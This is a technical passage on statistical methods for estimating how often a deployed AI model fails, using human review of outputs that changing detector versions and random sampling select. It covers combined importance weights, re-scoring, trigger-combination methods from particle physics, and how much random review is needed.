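In practice the developer has to estimate p(x). Kallus and colleagues proved that, in large samples, a cross-fitted estimate that converges to p(x) gives the same variance as the true p(x), and that almost no other estimator can do better, even outside this class.

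### When the developer also has to estimate the review rates

The limit V* is the same when the developer doesn't know the selection rules and has to estimate π̄(x) from the data. The reason is clearest from the bias. If the developer uses an estimate π̂(x) in place of π̄(x), outputs like x contribute m + (π̄/π̂)(p − m) on average, so the bias is

(π̄(x)/π̂(x) − 1) × (p(x) − m(x))

The bias is zero if either the review rates or the predictions are right, a property called *double robustness*. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply. Kallus and colleagues showed that the estimator still reaches V* if the product of the errors shrinks faster than 1/√N, for example when each shrinks faster than N to the power −1/4.

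Suppose the true random-review rate in the example was 0.5% in both periods, but the developer believed it was 1%. Without predictions, the estimate for the "neither high" group would be 100 failures instead of 200. With a predictor that expects 160 failures there, the estimate would be 160 + 0.5 × 40 = 180. How much the predictor reduces this error depends on its accuracy among outputs the detectors miss, and the pool has only four such failures to learn from. Estimating the review rates requires a record of which outputs in the stream reached reviewers and of the information used to select them.

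### The experiments on handwritten digits

Kallus and colleagues tested their estimators on optdigits and pendigits, two public datasets of handwritten digits. They treated each guess at a digit as an action, with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The policy to evaluate was a classifier trained on 30% of the data. Of the two older policies, one followed this classifier 95% of the time and the other 5%, and both guessed at random otherwise. The closer policy's log ranged from a tenth to ten times the size of the other log. Kallus and colleagues estimated the policies' probabilities with logistic regression and two-fold cross-fitting instead of giving the estimators the true values. They repeated each setting 200 times.

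Combined weights with predictions outperformed the older methods, none of which was best throughout. On optdigits, for example, precision weighting with predictions was the best older method when the closer policy's log was small, but combined weights without predictions did better when it was large.

Kallus and colleagues also tested a way to choose the predictor g when no available model can match p(x). Unless g is exactly right, fixing the batch sizes gives a lower variance than leaving them to chance, so their method chooses the g that minimises the variance within batches. Its error was up to 45% lower than that of a version that ignored the batches. It usually outperformed the ordinary predictions too, although these did better on optdigits when the closer policy's log was large.

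Both versions use predictions, so the 45% doesn't measure what predictions add. It is also unlikely to hold for rare failures. In the two-detector example without predictions, fixing the batch sizes instead of leaving them to chance lowers the combined estimate's variance of 11,180 by only about 0.2.

### How much predictions help with rare failures

Without predictions, each output contributes about p/π̄ to the variance. Perfect predictions lower this to p(1 − p)/π̄, a reduction of p²/π̄. In a group where every output has the same inclusion probability, the variance falls by a fraction Σp²/Σp, which is the average predicted probability among the true failures. The predictor therefore helps only to the extent that it gives high probabilities to failures.

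In the "neither high" group, a predictor that knows only the group's failure rate gives each output a failure probability of 200/92,000, which reduces the group's sampling variance by about 0.2%. If a better predictor could narrow the 200 failures down to 1,000 outputs, each with a 20% chance of being a failure, it would reduce that variance by 20%. The table shows the effect on the whole estimate. Its totals include the variation in which outputs arrive, about 90 to 110 in the last two rows.

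| Predictor | Variance from "neither high" | Total variance | Standard error, on 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 11,184 | 106 |
| Failure rate of each group | 9,978 | 11,030 | 105 |
| Same, but narrows the 200 failures to 1,000 outputs | 8,000 | 9,072 | 95 |

The developer could get about the same improvement as in the last row by raising random review from 1% to 1.25%, which means reading about 240 more outputs per period. If the predictor already exists, using it takes almost no extra work, but building one for this purpose might not be worth the trouble.

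A bad predictor leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it much noisier. If the true chance is p and the prediction is m, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − m)², so predicting more than twice the true chance is worse than predicting zero. If a predictor gave every output in the "neither high" group a 10% chance and each output had its own independent draw for review, the group's variance would be more than five times as large as without predictions. Classifiers trained on the unweighted pool tend to overestimate the chance in this way.

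### Control variates built from the selection rules

A predicted label is also a control variate. Owen and Zhou's *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling* (2000) built its control variates from the sampling densities, as Kondapaneni and colleagues later did. He and Owen's *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) restates and proves the resulting guarantee that, with the best coefficients, the variance is never higher than it would be using only the samples from the single best technique. The balance heuristic is the same method without the control variates, so its variance can exceed that limit by the small margin in Veach's bound.

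This kind of control variate does little for rare events. He and Owen simulated an event with a probability of about 7 in 100,000, using 100,000 draws from 109 sampling distributions, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. When they sampled all the distributions equally, control variates reduced the variance by about 6%. Optimising the share of draws from each distribution alone reduced the variance about 25-fold, and control variates then removed less than 1% of what was left. By contrast, control variates more than halved the variance for a function with a sharp spike when the shares were equal.

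Unlike control variates built from the review rates, a predicted label can separate the 200 missed failures from the other 91,800 outputs in their group if the model behind it picks up something that both detectors missed.

### Prediction-powered inference and unequal sampling

Recent work mostly calls this approach *prediction-powered inference*, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which generalised older tools from survey sampling. The basic version adds the average prediction over unlabelled data to the average error over labelled data. It assumes nothing about the predictor's quality, but it assumes that the labelled items are a random sample. With a predictor that gives every output the same score, it would return the raw rate of 9.5% for the example's pool.

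An extension called PPI++ deals with poor predictors by multiplying the predictions by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. Song and colleagues explain that, in large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone. This guarantee is less useful when failures are rare. In the example, the best λ would depend largely on the four reviewed failures that neither detector scores high.

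Several extensions drop the assumption of random labelling. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) weights each labelled item by one over its probability of selection and computes confidence intervals by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data. In large samples, these intervals are valid whatever the quality of the predictor and no wider than intervals that ignore the predictions. The method also handles clustered data, so it would suit a team that reviews all of an account's outputs together.

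*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) covers labelled data that come from a different population, and weights each labelled item by the odds that an item like it is unlabelled. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers labels collected in successive waves, the closest of these designs to a series of review batches.

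Predictions can also guide which outputs to review next. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) cites a result by Zrnic and Candès that the best labelling probability for estimating an average is proportional to the square root of the expected squared prediction error. Suppose the developer in the example had run both detectors in both periods and used each group's failure rate as the prediction. With the same 6,410 reviews, this rule would send reviewers about 25% of the outputs that both detectors score high, 15% of those that only B scores high, 8% of those that only A scores high and 2.4% of the rest. The standard error would fall from 106 to about 79, but reviewers would find about 316 failures instead of 608.

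## Working out what every detector version would have done with each output

Every estimator with combined weights divides by D(x), a sum with one term for each batch. For a transcript that reviewers read in batch 1, detector A's score and the review rates of period 1 determine one term. The other term depends on what detector B would have done with the transcript, and B may not have existed when the transcript arrived. The developer finds out by *re-scoring*, or running a detector version on outputs collected under another version.

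### From stored settings to a weight

To re-score an output, the developer needs the detector exactly as it ran, including the model weights, the prompt if the detector is a language model, and the preprocessing, such as how the system shortened long transcripts. The developer also needs the size of each stream, the dates on which thresholds and review rates changed, and any minor rules that affected sampling. For example, when a new post has no risk score yet, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest use a substitute, such as the day's median score, so that the post can enter the sample. To work out what such a post's chance of being sampled would have been on another day, the team would need that day's median.

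Suppose a transcript from batch 1 scores 0.82 on detector A, whose threshold is 0.6, and 0.41 on detector B, whose threshold is 0.5. Only A flags it, so its inclusion probability is 0.5 under the first rule and 0.01 under the second, and D is 51,000. If the developer had raised A's threshold to 0.9 for the last third of period 1, that third would be a separate batch with a stream of 33,333 outputs, in which the transcript would have had a 1% chance of review. D would then be 66,667 × 0.5 + 33,333 × 0.01 + 100,000 × 0.01 ≈ 34,667. Overlooking the change would make the transcript's weight about a third too small.

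Changing a threshold requires no new computation if the developer stored the scores, and changing a review rate requires only the new rate. When the detector version changes, the developer has to run the new version on all the earlier reviewed outputs and the earlier versions on the new version's batch. The two-detector example requires 6,410 extra scores. To estimate a failure rate or a recall, only the 608 failures need them, since the other outputs add zero to the sums. Training a classifier requires weights for all 6,410 outputs.

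Two checks catch most mistakes. One is to run detector A again on batch 1 and compare the results with the scores logged at the time. The other is to add up 1/D(x) over all reviewed outputs, failures or not. The sum should be close to 1, because it estimates the share of outputs in the stream that are outputs of any kind. In the example it is

1,000/100,000 + 2,040/51,000 + 1,530/51,000 + 1,840/2,000 = 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.92 = 1

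With a separate random draw for each output, the sum would typically differ from 1 by about 0.02. If the developer had recorded period 1's random-review rate as 2% instead of 1%, the sum would be 0.69. This check requires the reviewed outputs that turned out to be harmless, so they are worth keeping.

### The same problem in particle physics

Particle physicists have combined data in this way for decades. A collider produces far more collisions than its computers can store, so a system of *triggers* decides within moments which ones to save. One trigger might fire when the energy in part of the detector exceeds a threshold. If it fires too often, the system keeps only one in d of the events that fire it, and operators adjust this *downscale factor* d between runs as conditions change.

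Lendermann, Haller and colleagues (2009), in *Combining Triggers in HEP Data Analysis*, explain how to recover the original number of events from such data. In their setting, a run corresponds to a batch, 1/d to a review rate, and a run's luminosity L, which measures how many collisions it delivered, to the size of a stream. The trigger's *efficiency* ε is the chance that it fires on an event of a given kind. An event could simply get the weight d/ε of its own run, but they recommend a weight averaged over all the runs k:

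w = Σₖ Lₖ / Σₖ (Lₖ εₖ / dₖ)

With N in place of L and π in place of ε/d, this is the combined weight times the total size of the streams.

A test on simulated data compared the two weightings across 20 runs of 1,000 to 1,500 events each. Ten runs had downscale factors between 1 and 5, and the other ten had factors of around 100. Both weightings reproduced the original distribution, but the averaged weights gave a much smoother curve with smaller errors. For equal runs with factors of exactly 3 and 100, the formulas give an error about three times as large with run-by-run weights as with averaged weights. The correct averaged weight in that case is 5.8, the inverse of the average keep-rate, whereas averaging the factors themselves gives 51.5.

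The average is valid only while the trigger's definition stays the same, because an event that fired the trigger in one run must also have been able to fire it in any other. When operators change a trigger's threshold, Lendermann and colleagues therefore tell analysts to split the data at that point and weight each part separately. They advise operators not to redefine triggers often, although operators can change the downscale factors freely.

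A developer who kept the scores doesn't have to split the data, since the old scores show which outputs would have passed the new threshold. A developer who kept only the flags has the same problem as the physicists, unless the old detector still runs.

### Several detectors at once

Developers often run several detectors on the same stream, each of which can send an output to review. If πᵢ is the chance that detector i's route alone would send the output, and the routes make their random draws independently, then

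π = 1 − Π(1 − πᵢ)

Multiplying together each route's chance of not sending an output to review gives the chance that no route sends it. Subtracting that from 1 gives the output's inclusion probability. If two detectors flag an output and each has a review rate of 50%, its inclusion probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The developer calculates this probability for every batch and uses it in D(x) as before.

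Lendermann and colleagues call this the *inclusion method*. They compared it with a simpler *exclusion method*, which considers only the trigger with the smallest downscale factor among those that fired and discards the event if that trigger did not keep it. Their simulation had 20 runs of 500 to 600 events and three triggers, with downscale factors of around 50, 40 and 20. Both methods recovered the original distribution, and the inclusion method had the smaller error because it uses every stored event. With two triggers, it can reduce the error by a factor of up to √2 when both fire on the same events and have large, similar downscale factors. They note that the improvement is rather small in many practical setups.

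The formula fails if the draws are not independent. Some trigger systems count events and keep every tenth one. Two nearly identical triggers then count in step and keep the same events, so the chance of keeping an event is 0.1 rather than the 0.19 the formula gives. The formula would fail in the same way for a developer who reviews every tenth flagged output from each of two similar detectors. A simple solution is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each output and select the output through every route whose rate is above that number. The inclusion probability is then exactly the highest of the rates.

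Buzatu, Warburton and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel in situ Trigger Combination Method*, worked with a harder case from a Higgs boson search at Fermilab, with three triggers and several years of data. One trigger went through four versions, another was added after about a quarter of the data had been collected, and the third had a bug at the start, so they treated it as absent for that period. A developer can do the same with a detector that malfunctioned for a week by setting its πᵢ to zero for that week and dropping the outputs that only it sent to review then.

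Buzatu and colleagues put the correlations between the three triggers at 60–80%. They had only an estimate of each trigger's chance of firing, and because the triggers were correlated, they couldn't multiply those chances as if they were independent. Instead, they chose the trigger most likely to accept each event, before checking which triggers had fired, and ignored the others. They lost only 1–2% of their events this way.

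The loss was small because nearly every event had at least one trigger that was almost certain to accept it. Review rates are usually much lower. In Buzatu and colleagues' illustration, an event with three triggers that each have a 50% chance is 1.75 times as likely to enter the data under the inclusion method. A developer who can re-run the detectors also doesn't need the workaround, because they know whether each detector flags the output. The formula holds even if two detectors agree on every output, as long as the draws for review are separate.

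When detectors run in sequence, an output cleared by the first never gets a score from the second, which takes more compute. Trigger systems in particle physics save computing time in the same way, and Lendermann and colleagues advise physicists to calculate the missing decisions afterwards. This requires the original selection code and the calibration constants in use at the time. The equivalent for an AI developer is to run the second detector on reviewed outputs that the first would have cleared.

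### Review quotas and daily cut-offs

Review teams often have a fixed daily capacity instead of a fixed rate. Suppose reviewers read 500 flagged outputs a day, picked at random. On a day with 1,000 flagged outputs, π is 0.5 for each of them, and on a day with 2,500 it is 0.2. Each day is strictly its own batch, and the developer must store the number of flagged outputs along with the quota. However, as long as the detector and threshold stay the same, D(x) needs only the sum of Nₜπₜ over the days, so the developer can store one total for flagged outputs and one for the rest, or equivalently an average rate weighted by stream size. Buzatu and colleagues similarly used an average downscale factor for each version of a trigger whose factor changed automatically with beam intensity.

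If reviewers start with the highest scores instead, the quota sets a cut-off that changes with the day's traffic. Outputs above the cut-off are always reviewed, while those below it are reviewed only if they are selected at random.

Dobi and colleagues' system at Pinterest combines a fixed quota with a smoothly varying chance of selection. Each post's weight w is its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates the key −log(U)/w, and selects the m posts with the smallest keys, where m is the day's quota. It then stores the largest selected key, τ.

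A post's key is below τ when U is greater than e^(−wτ), which happens with probability 1 − e^(−wτ). This gives

π ≈ 1 − e^(−wτ)

The result is approximate because τ depends on the draws, though this matters little when the quota is large. Suppose τ is 0.002 on a quiet day and 0.0005 on a busy one. A post with a weight of 200 has about a 33% chance of being selected on the quiet day and a 10% chance on the busy one. With τ and the score version from each day, the team could work out the chance any stored post would have had on any other day.

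In practice the team estimates each day separately with that day's weights, rather than combining days in this way, and then takes a seven-day moving average. This amounts to an own-rule average with equal weight for each day. Combined weights would probably gain little here, because the selection formula barely changes from one day to the next. The moving average also works when the mix of posts changes from day to day. If the daily errors are independent, it divides the standard error by √7, or about 2.6. Real errors are often correlated, so Dobi and colleagues treat that as a best case and check it against past data.

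The selection formula changes when the team updates its scoring model. Besides comparing the estimates based on old and new scores, the team can compute a third estimate that leaves the risk score out of the selection weights. All three should agree within their margins of error. In the earlier simulation of degraded scores, the intervals widened because the share of violating posts in the sample fell from 1.9% to 1.2% and then 0.8%. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how unevenly the weights are spread, stayed about the same, so it didn't reveal the problem. Dobi and colleagues therefore also monitor the number of violating posts in the sample.

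### Scores that change from one run to the next

Some detectors can score the same output differently on each run, especially language models that generate their judgement with some randomness. The safe procedure is to use the logged score for the detector that was in use when the output arrived and one fresh score for each of the others. On average, a fresh score behaves like the score the output would have received when that detector was in use, so the estimate remains unbiased.

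Overwriting the logged score with one from a re-run is a mistake. A failure that scored just above detector A's threshold and scores low on B has a weight of 1.96 when the estimate is expressed as failures per 100,000 outputs. If a re-run of A scores it just below the threshold and that score replaces the logged one, the weight becomes 50 and the estimate rises by 48, against a true count of 1,000.

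These errors don't cancel out, because flagged outputs make up most of the pool. An output that B scores low and that A flags in half of its runs has an inclusion probability in period 1 of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255. On average, the estimate counts such an output once if it uses logged scores, but nearly seven times if it uses overwritten scores.

A developer can also run A many times on each borderline output and use the average inclusion probability, 0.255, in every weight. This reduces these outputs' contribution to the variance by a factor of about seven, but it takes many runs. With 20 runs per output, errors in the average would still inflate the count of these outputs by about 5%.

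### When the detector or the transcript is gone

Sometimes the developer can't re-score old transcripts, because a vendor has withdrawn a model that ran as a detector or because privacy rules required the transcripts to be deleted. Before deleting transcripts, the developer can run every existing detector on them and store the scores with the labels. A deleted failure still counts towards the estimate if its D(x) was kept, but the developer can't add a later detector's term to that D(x). The developer also can't fully re-score a transcript that a detector cut short, because a later detector might have reacted to the part that the model never produced.

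Physicists can't rerun a trigger on an old collision with different settings, so they estimate the trigger's efficiency for similar events. They take the events collected by a reference trigger that relies on different information and calculate the share on which the trigger being studied also fired.

Using a trigger's efficiency in place of its actual decisions can even reduce the error, as an example from Lendermann and colleagues shows. One trigger fires on every event, but the system keeps only one event in ten. A second trigger fires on half of the events, and the system keeps them all. If analysts use the second trigger's actual decisions, its events get a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 10, and the error is 2.35 times the square root of the number of events. If they use the 50% efficiency instead, every event has the same chance of being in the data, 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.55,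 and the same weight of 1.82. The error falls to 1.35 times the square root of the number of events. Both calculations use the inclusion method, and the gain comes from making the weights equal. The second calculation assumes that the analysts know the efficiency accurately, and Lendermann and colleagues warn that any error in it adds to the uncertainty of the result.

A developer could try the same with a withdrawn detector A, replacing its decision on each output with the share of similar outputs that it flagged, such as those on which detector B makes the same decision. But the share has to be calculated among failures, because A flags about 4% of all the outputs that B scores low but a third of the failures among them. Using the shares for all outputs would give a pooled estimate of 2,235 failures per 100,000 instead of 1,000. Physicists avoid this error by measuring efficiency only on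 events that pass the selection for their analysis.

Using the shares among failures gives an estimate of 1,000, and its standard error would be only about 50 if the developer knew the shares exactly. But the developer has to estimate them from batch 1, where the one-third figure is based on only two failures that reviewers found in a random sample. If they had found one instead of two, the estimate for the outputs that B scores low would drop from 300 to about 204. The standard error of 50 leaves out this uncertainty, which is about as large as the uncertainty the developer was trying to remove.

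### Combining only within groups

The simpler fallback is to combine only the batches whose detectors can score each other's outputs. The developer sorts the batches into groups. If G is one group, N_G the total size of its streams and N the total over all the groups, the estimate is

Σ_G (N_G / N) × Σ y(x) / D_G(x), where D_G(x) = Σₜ Nₜ πₜ(x)

The sum in D_G includes only the batches in the group, and the inner sum of the estimate runs over the group's reviewed outputs. This is the combined estimator when all batches are in one group, and the own-rule estimator when each batch is its own group.

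Statisticians call this a *partial mixture*. Elvira, Martino and colleagues (2015) proved in *Efficient Multiple Importance Sampling Estimators* that, however the developer forms the groups, its variance is at least that of full combination and at most that of own-rule weights. The groups can also differ in size. Grouping can't help with only two batches. If A and B can't score each other's outputs, the developer has to use own-rule weights, which give 1.84 times the variance of the combined estimate.

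The variance depends on which detectors share a group. Suppose the developer ran detector A in periods 1 and 3 and detector B in periods 2 and 4. Grouping each A period with a B period gives a variance of 5,592, the same as combining all four. Grouping the two A periods together and the two B periods together gives 10,300, the same as own-rule weights. If A is a withdrawn vendor model, the developer has to use the second arrangement. If compute is the only constraint, it makes sense to group detectors that disagree.

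When there are many rules, fairly small groups can be enough. Elvira and colleagues drew one sample from each of 4,096 bell-shaped distributions scattered across a square and used the samples to estimate the average of a target distribution with five peaks. They assigned the distributions to groups at random and repeated the experiment 500 times.

| Group size | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 (own-rule weights) | 6.81 |
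| 2 | 3.38 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 0.76 |
| 4,096 (full combination) | 0.74 |

Groups of 64 came close to full combination with 98.4% fewer calculations. A team with a dozen detector versions has less to gain, because the whole difference is a factor of 1.84 in the two-detector example and 9 here.

Saving compute is rarely a good reason to use groups for review data. *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling* (Elvira, Martino and colleagues, 2015) recommends full combination whenever evaluating the target takes much more work than evaluating the sampling distributions. In review data, evaluating the target means paying a person to read a transcript, which usually costs far more than running a classifier on it. The number of scores grows with the square of the number of versions. With 50 versions and 3,000 reviewed outputs each, full re-scoring takes 7.5 million scores, more than the 5 million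 needed to score the original 50 streams of 100,000 outputs. If a tenth of the reviewed outputs are failures and the developer needs only a failure rate, re-scoring just the failures is enough, which takes 750,000 scores.

The developer should choose the groups before looking at the data. Elvira and colleagues mention a variant that forms groups after drawing the samples, which lowers variance but introduces bias. Each group must also cover every kind of output by itself. A group without random review would miss failures that none of its detectors flags.

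### When re-scoring works in one direction only

If detector A has been withdrawn, the developer can't run it on batch 2 but can still run B on batch 1, for which the log already contains A's scores. Having both detectors' scores for batch 1 is enough to improve on own-rule weights.

As before, an estimate is unbiased if Σₛ Nₛπₛ(x)vₛ(x) = 1 for every possible failure x, where vₛ(x) is its weight in batch s. The developer can let batch 2 supply a share h of this total and batch 1 the rest, with one value of h for outputs that B scores high and another for those that B scores low. With a stream size N of 100,000 in both periods, the weights are

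h / (N π_B(x)) for a failure in batch 2;
(1 − h) / (N π_A(x)) for a failure in batch 1.

Each weight depends only on which rule collected the output and on B's score, which the developer has for both batches. Batch 2 is a much better source for outputs that B scores high, so h should be large for them. In the example, the best values of h are 96% for outputs that B scores high and 40% for the rest. If the developer deleted the transcripts of batch 1 but kept detector A, the same method works with A's score in place of B's.

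| What the developer can re-score | Variance | Compared with combined weights | Standard error, on 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both batches | 11,184 | 1.00 | 106 |
| Batch 1 only (detector A withdrawn) | 13,411 | 1.20 | 116 |
| Batch 2 only (batch 1 transcripts deleted) | 15,504 | 1.39 | 125 |
| Neither batch | 20,600 | 1.84 | 144 |

The shares can be approximate. With detector A withdrawn, rough values of 90% and 50% give a variance of 13,992, still much closer to the variance of the combined estimate than to that of own-rule weights. The developer should set the shares from the review rates or earlier data, because shares fitted to the same labels could bias the estimate, as precision weighting does.

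## Thresholds that leave some outputs with no chance of review

Re-scoring gives the developer D(x) for every output in the pool, but it can't add outputs that no rule could have selected. In the two-detector example, reviewers read 1% of the outputs that the current detector did not flag. If the developer had skipped this random review and sent only flagged outputs to reviewers, every output below the threshold would have had an inclusion probability of zero, and the pool would contain none of them to weight.

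No estimator can use the review records alone to determine how many failures are among the outputs that neither detector flags. *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) shows why with two imaginary advertising markets. Both have two kinds of web page, and the old system always shows one ad on the first kind and another ad on the second. A new system would swap the ads. The swapped ads never earn anything in one market and always do in the other, but the old system's logs are identical in both. Similarly, the developer's review records would be the same whether the 92,000 outputs that neither detector flags contained no failures, 200 or 50,000.

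### What each weighting needs

Own-rule weights give the right answer on average only if

πₛ(x) > 0 for every batch s and every output x that could be a failure.

Combined weights need only

Σₛ Nₛ πₛ(x) > 0 for every output x that could be a failure,

which means that at least one rule could have sent x to review. Agarwal and colleagues state the same pair of conditions for logs of recommendations, where the naive estimator needs every old policy to cover the new one and the balanced estimator needs only their average to do so. Training a classifier needs coverage of harmless outputs too, because they add to the loss.

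The table shows the average estimates for the example without random review.

| Group | True failures | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Own-rule average | Combined weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Only A high | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Only B high | 300 | 0 | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Neither high | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 700 | 600 | 800 |

The combined estimate has a standard error of about 35, compared with 106 when reviewers also read a random 1%, but it is 200 too low. Collecting more data under the same rules would only bring it closer to 800. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that, in general, the size of the bias equals the total reward on the actions the old policy could never take, which here is the 200 missed failures. Capping large weights, a common way to reduce variance,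 does not reduce this bias.

The gap can also make the developer choose the wrong detector. Suppose a candidate detector C catches the 400 failures that both A and B flag and the 200 that neither does. Its recall is 60%, better than A's 50%. Measured on the pool, however, C's recall would be 400/800 = 50% and A's would be 500/800 = 62.5%. Sachdeva and colleagues show that such mistakes can persist however much data there is. One remedy that worked particularly well in their experiments is to consider only new policies that rarely act where the log has no data. The developer can apply a similar test without labels by running C on the stored streams and counting its flags on outputs that no rule could have sent to review.

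### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose a developer raises one detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 between two periods of equal size, and reviewers read half of the flagged outputs in each. In each period, 500 failures score above 0.7, 200 score between 0.5 and 0.7, and 300 score below 0.5. The estimate is 700 failures from batch 1 and 500 from batch 2, so a chart would show a 29% fall caused entirely by the threshold change. The own-rule average is 600. Combined weights give 700, because failures scoring between the two thresholds have D = 100,000 × 0.5 = 50,000, all of it from period 1.

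Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 gives the same figures in reverse order. Either way, the pool covers everything above the lowest threshold the developer has used. After an increase, the old batch is the only source of data on outputs scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, however long the new threshold stays in place, and the estimate depends on failures in that band being as common now as they were then. When reviewers start from the highest scores and stop at a daily quota, the cut-off is lowest on the day with the fewest outputs.

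A change of detector version is harder to follow, because a score of 0.5 on detector B doesn't mean the same as 0.5 on detector A. Even with a lower threshold, the new version can fail to flag some outputs that the old one flagged. In the example, B flags fewer outputs than A (4,000 instead of 5,000) and catches more failures (700 instead of 500), but it misses 100 failures that A caught. Only batch 1 contains those 100 failures, so a developer who deleted it as out of date would lower the combined estimate from 800 to 700.

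Items above the threshold can also go unreviewed. If a system automatically blocks the highest-scoring prompts, reviewers may never see the worst cases. Meta's use of language models to clear posts from the review queue has a similar effect unless people still read a sample of the cleared posts.

### Treating a series of fixed rules as one random rule

Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, explain why rules that leave nothing to chance can still produce usable data if the rules change over time. Suppose an advertising system always shows the same ad on a given page until someone updates the system. It shows ad a on day 1 and ad b on day 2. If the two days bring equal numbers of visits of the same kind, the log is equivalent, on average, to one from a system that tosses a fair coin for each visit, because the day on which a visit arrives is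 a matter of chance.

Formally, they replace the T policies in force at successive events with their average:

π̄(x) = (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(x)

For review data, the events are all the outputs in the streams. Batch s contributes Nₛ identical terms, so π̄(x) is D(x) divided by the total size of the streams, and the same argument gives the combined weight again. If reviewers read every flagged output and nothing else, an output that only A flags is certain to be reviewed in period 1 and has no chance of review in period 2. Its average probability of review is 0.5, so each such failure in the pool counts as two across both streams.

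The proof assumes that inputs come from the same distribution throughout. For a system that rotates through several known policies, Langford and colleagues make the related assumption that the choice of policy at any moment doesn't depend on the input. A developer who raises the threshold because a wave of attacks has filled the review queue violates both assumptions, since the inputs changed along with the threshold. Strehl and colleagues also assume that the policies don't depend on the data used to evaluate them, but a retrained detector usually does.

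In the conference version of the paper, Strehl and colleagues tested the idea on 64.7 million visits to Yahoo's front page. For each visit, the site had picked a news article at random from about 20, so they could work out the true click rate of any policy. They simulated a learning algorithm that makes no random choices and kept only the visits where its choice matched the article shown. From these they estimated how often the algorithm would show each article, and then the click rate of a different policy. The result was reasonably accurate over a wide range of settings, even though the algorithm learned from earlier clicks, which broke the assumption about evaluation data. Treating the log as if it were random gave a very poor estimate.

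For failure data, the main limit is that a failure with no chance of review under any detector still has an average review probability of zero. Rotating from A to B covers the 400 failures per stream on which they disagree, but not the 200 that both miss. Strehl and colleagues also set a minimum on the estimated probabilities to avoid huge weights, so their method undervalues ads that the system rarely showed but never drastically overvalues any. That is acceptable in advertising, where the worst outcome is overlooking a good ad, but with failures the same error makes the model look safer than it is.

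For a rule that never changes, *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) uses the cases near the decision boundary. Outputs that score just above a threshold should be much like those just below it, so reviewed outputs near the threshold can be used to estimate how common failures are there. To extend the result to all inputs, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference in reward between two actions is the same for every input. In review data, this would mean that failures are equally common at every score, which can't be true of a useful detector. Without that assumption, the method can still help estimate how many more failures a slightly lower threshold would catch. Narita and colleagues applied it in a similar way to the online marketplace Mercari, which used a fixed rule to decide which customers received a coupon, and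 predicted that sending coupons to more customers would bring in more than it cost.

### How much random review is enough

Failures outside the riskiest tier can outnumber those inside it. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranks 46,479 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by risk. A panel of language models labelled 3,000 of them, drawn from the different risk tiers. The panel found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest translations, or about 140. Weighting each tier by its size gives an estimate of about 1,363 major errors in the whole collection, a rate of 2.9%. Sending only the 500 riskiest translations to the panel would have missed about nine in ten of these errors.

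In the two-detector example, the random-review rate largely determines the precision of the combined estimate.

| Random-review rate, both periods | Outputs read at random | Failures found that neither detector flags | Standard error, on 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 478 | 1 | 203 |
| 0.5% | 955 | 2 | 146 |
| 1% | 1,910 | 4 | 106 |
| 2% | 3,820 | 8 | 79 |
| 4% | 7,640 | 16 | 60 |

Raising the rate from 1% to 2% adds 1,910 reviews, about 30% on top of the 6,410 that reviewers already do, and cuts the standard error by a quarter. Doubling the rate again to 4% would add twice as many reviews and reduce the standard error by less.

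A very small amount of random review can give a worse estimate than none. Leaving out the 200 missed failures produces an error of 200. If reviewers find k of them on average across the two periods, the standard error from this group is about 200/√k. Random review reduces the typical error only when reviewers can expect to find more than one of these failures, which here requires a review rate above 0.25%. A smaller sample can still show that missed failures exist, which the flagged outputs alone cannot.

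The developer could instead drop the detectors and pick all 6,410 outputs at random. The standard error would be about 125, and reviewers would find about 64 failures instead of 608. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing uniformly at random minimizes the worst-case error when nothing is known about the rewards or the policy to be evaluated later. It also notes that this error can be very high, and that uniform choice stops being optimal as soon as some information is available. A detector score is such information, so the developer can use it to set review rates, including higher rates just below the threshold, as long as no output's rate falls to zero.

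### Reporting only what the rules covered

Without random review, the developer can still report an accurate failure rate for the outputs that at least one rule could have sent to review. In the example, A or B flags 8,000 of every 100,000 outputs, and 800 of those are failures. The report would give a failure rate of 10% among the 8% of outputs the rules covered, and say that nobody had reviewed the other 92%. Dividing the 800 failures by all 100,000 outputs gives 0.8%, which is a lower limit on the overall failure rate, apart from sampling error.

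The developer can find the size of the covered region by running both detectors on the stored streams. If only the reviewed outputs were kept, the developer can estimate it by summing 1/D(x) over them. Here the sum is 0.08, but it would be about 1 if every output had a chance of review.

Survey statisticians call the deliberate exclusion of part of a population *cut-off sampling*. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) mentions business surveys, in which a statistical agency may accept the bias because the excluded businesses have small values. Applying that reasoning to AI failures is risky because, although each unflagged output is very unlikely to be a failure, there are so many unflagged outputs that they contain a fifth of all failures.

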